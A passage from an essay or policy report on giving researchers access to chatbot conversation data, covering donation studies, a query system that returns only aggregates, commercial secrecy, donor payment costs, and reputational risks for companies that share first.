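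The two studies may seem to conflict because they asked about different situations. Alzughbi and colleagues asked people whether they would join a study, while Tran and colleagues told participants that someone had already shared their conversations. Even the scenarios with consent said only that the user had been asked, not that the user had agreed. The results therefore favour donation over direct sharing by companies. But neither study tested a system like Sentinel, which people might object to much less because researchers would receive totals and never see a conversation.

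Fang (2026) warns in *AI-Wrapped* that people may hesitate to share their chats because they fear being judged, even if researchers remove personal details and store nothing afterwards. Even a large repository could therefore miss many of the most sensitive conversations.

### Secrets, costs and moving first

AI companies have commercial reasons not to share users' conversations. Nicholas cites a 2023 project in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained an open model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The training cost about $300, and the team rated the model's quality at roughly 90% of ChatGPT's. A competitor could use a leaked collection of chat logs in the same way. That risk is a reasonable argument against letting researchers download the logs, but not against a query system that returns only percentages. The argument is also weaker than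 it was in 2023, because WildChat and similar collections have since made millions of conversations public.

Collecting the data would cost less than one might expect. *Bowling with ChatGPT* paid people $7 for a survey and their conversation history. At that rate, paying half a million donors would cost $3.5 million, less than either OpenAI or Anthropic has set aside for its latest grants. Paying each donor $2 to complete a monthly questionnaire would add $12 million a year. Recruiting donors, protecting their data and checking everything that researchers take away would cost more, and UK Biobank expects manual checks alone to be very resource-intensive.

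Reputational risk may be the hardest problem. A company that lets outsiders count harmful conversations will get bad press about its chatbot, while a competitor that shares nothing avoids it. The NYU researchers argued in Tech Policy Press that openness could still help companies. Anyone can provoke a chatbot into saying something terrible and post the result online, so without good data on ordinary use, the public hears mostly about failures. That is true, but the argument will appeal mainly to companies that expect the data to make them look good.

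Companies could reduce the penalty for going first by agreeing on a set of questions and publishing their answers on the same day. Governments could eliminate that penalty by requiring all large chatbot services to take part. The EU's rules currently cover ChatGPT but not its main rivals. Since the Center for Humane Technology can't make companies cooperate, it wants researchers to work on the repository at the same time. Both efforts require much of the same preparation, including deciding what data researchers need and how to anonymize it.
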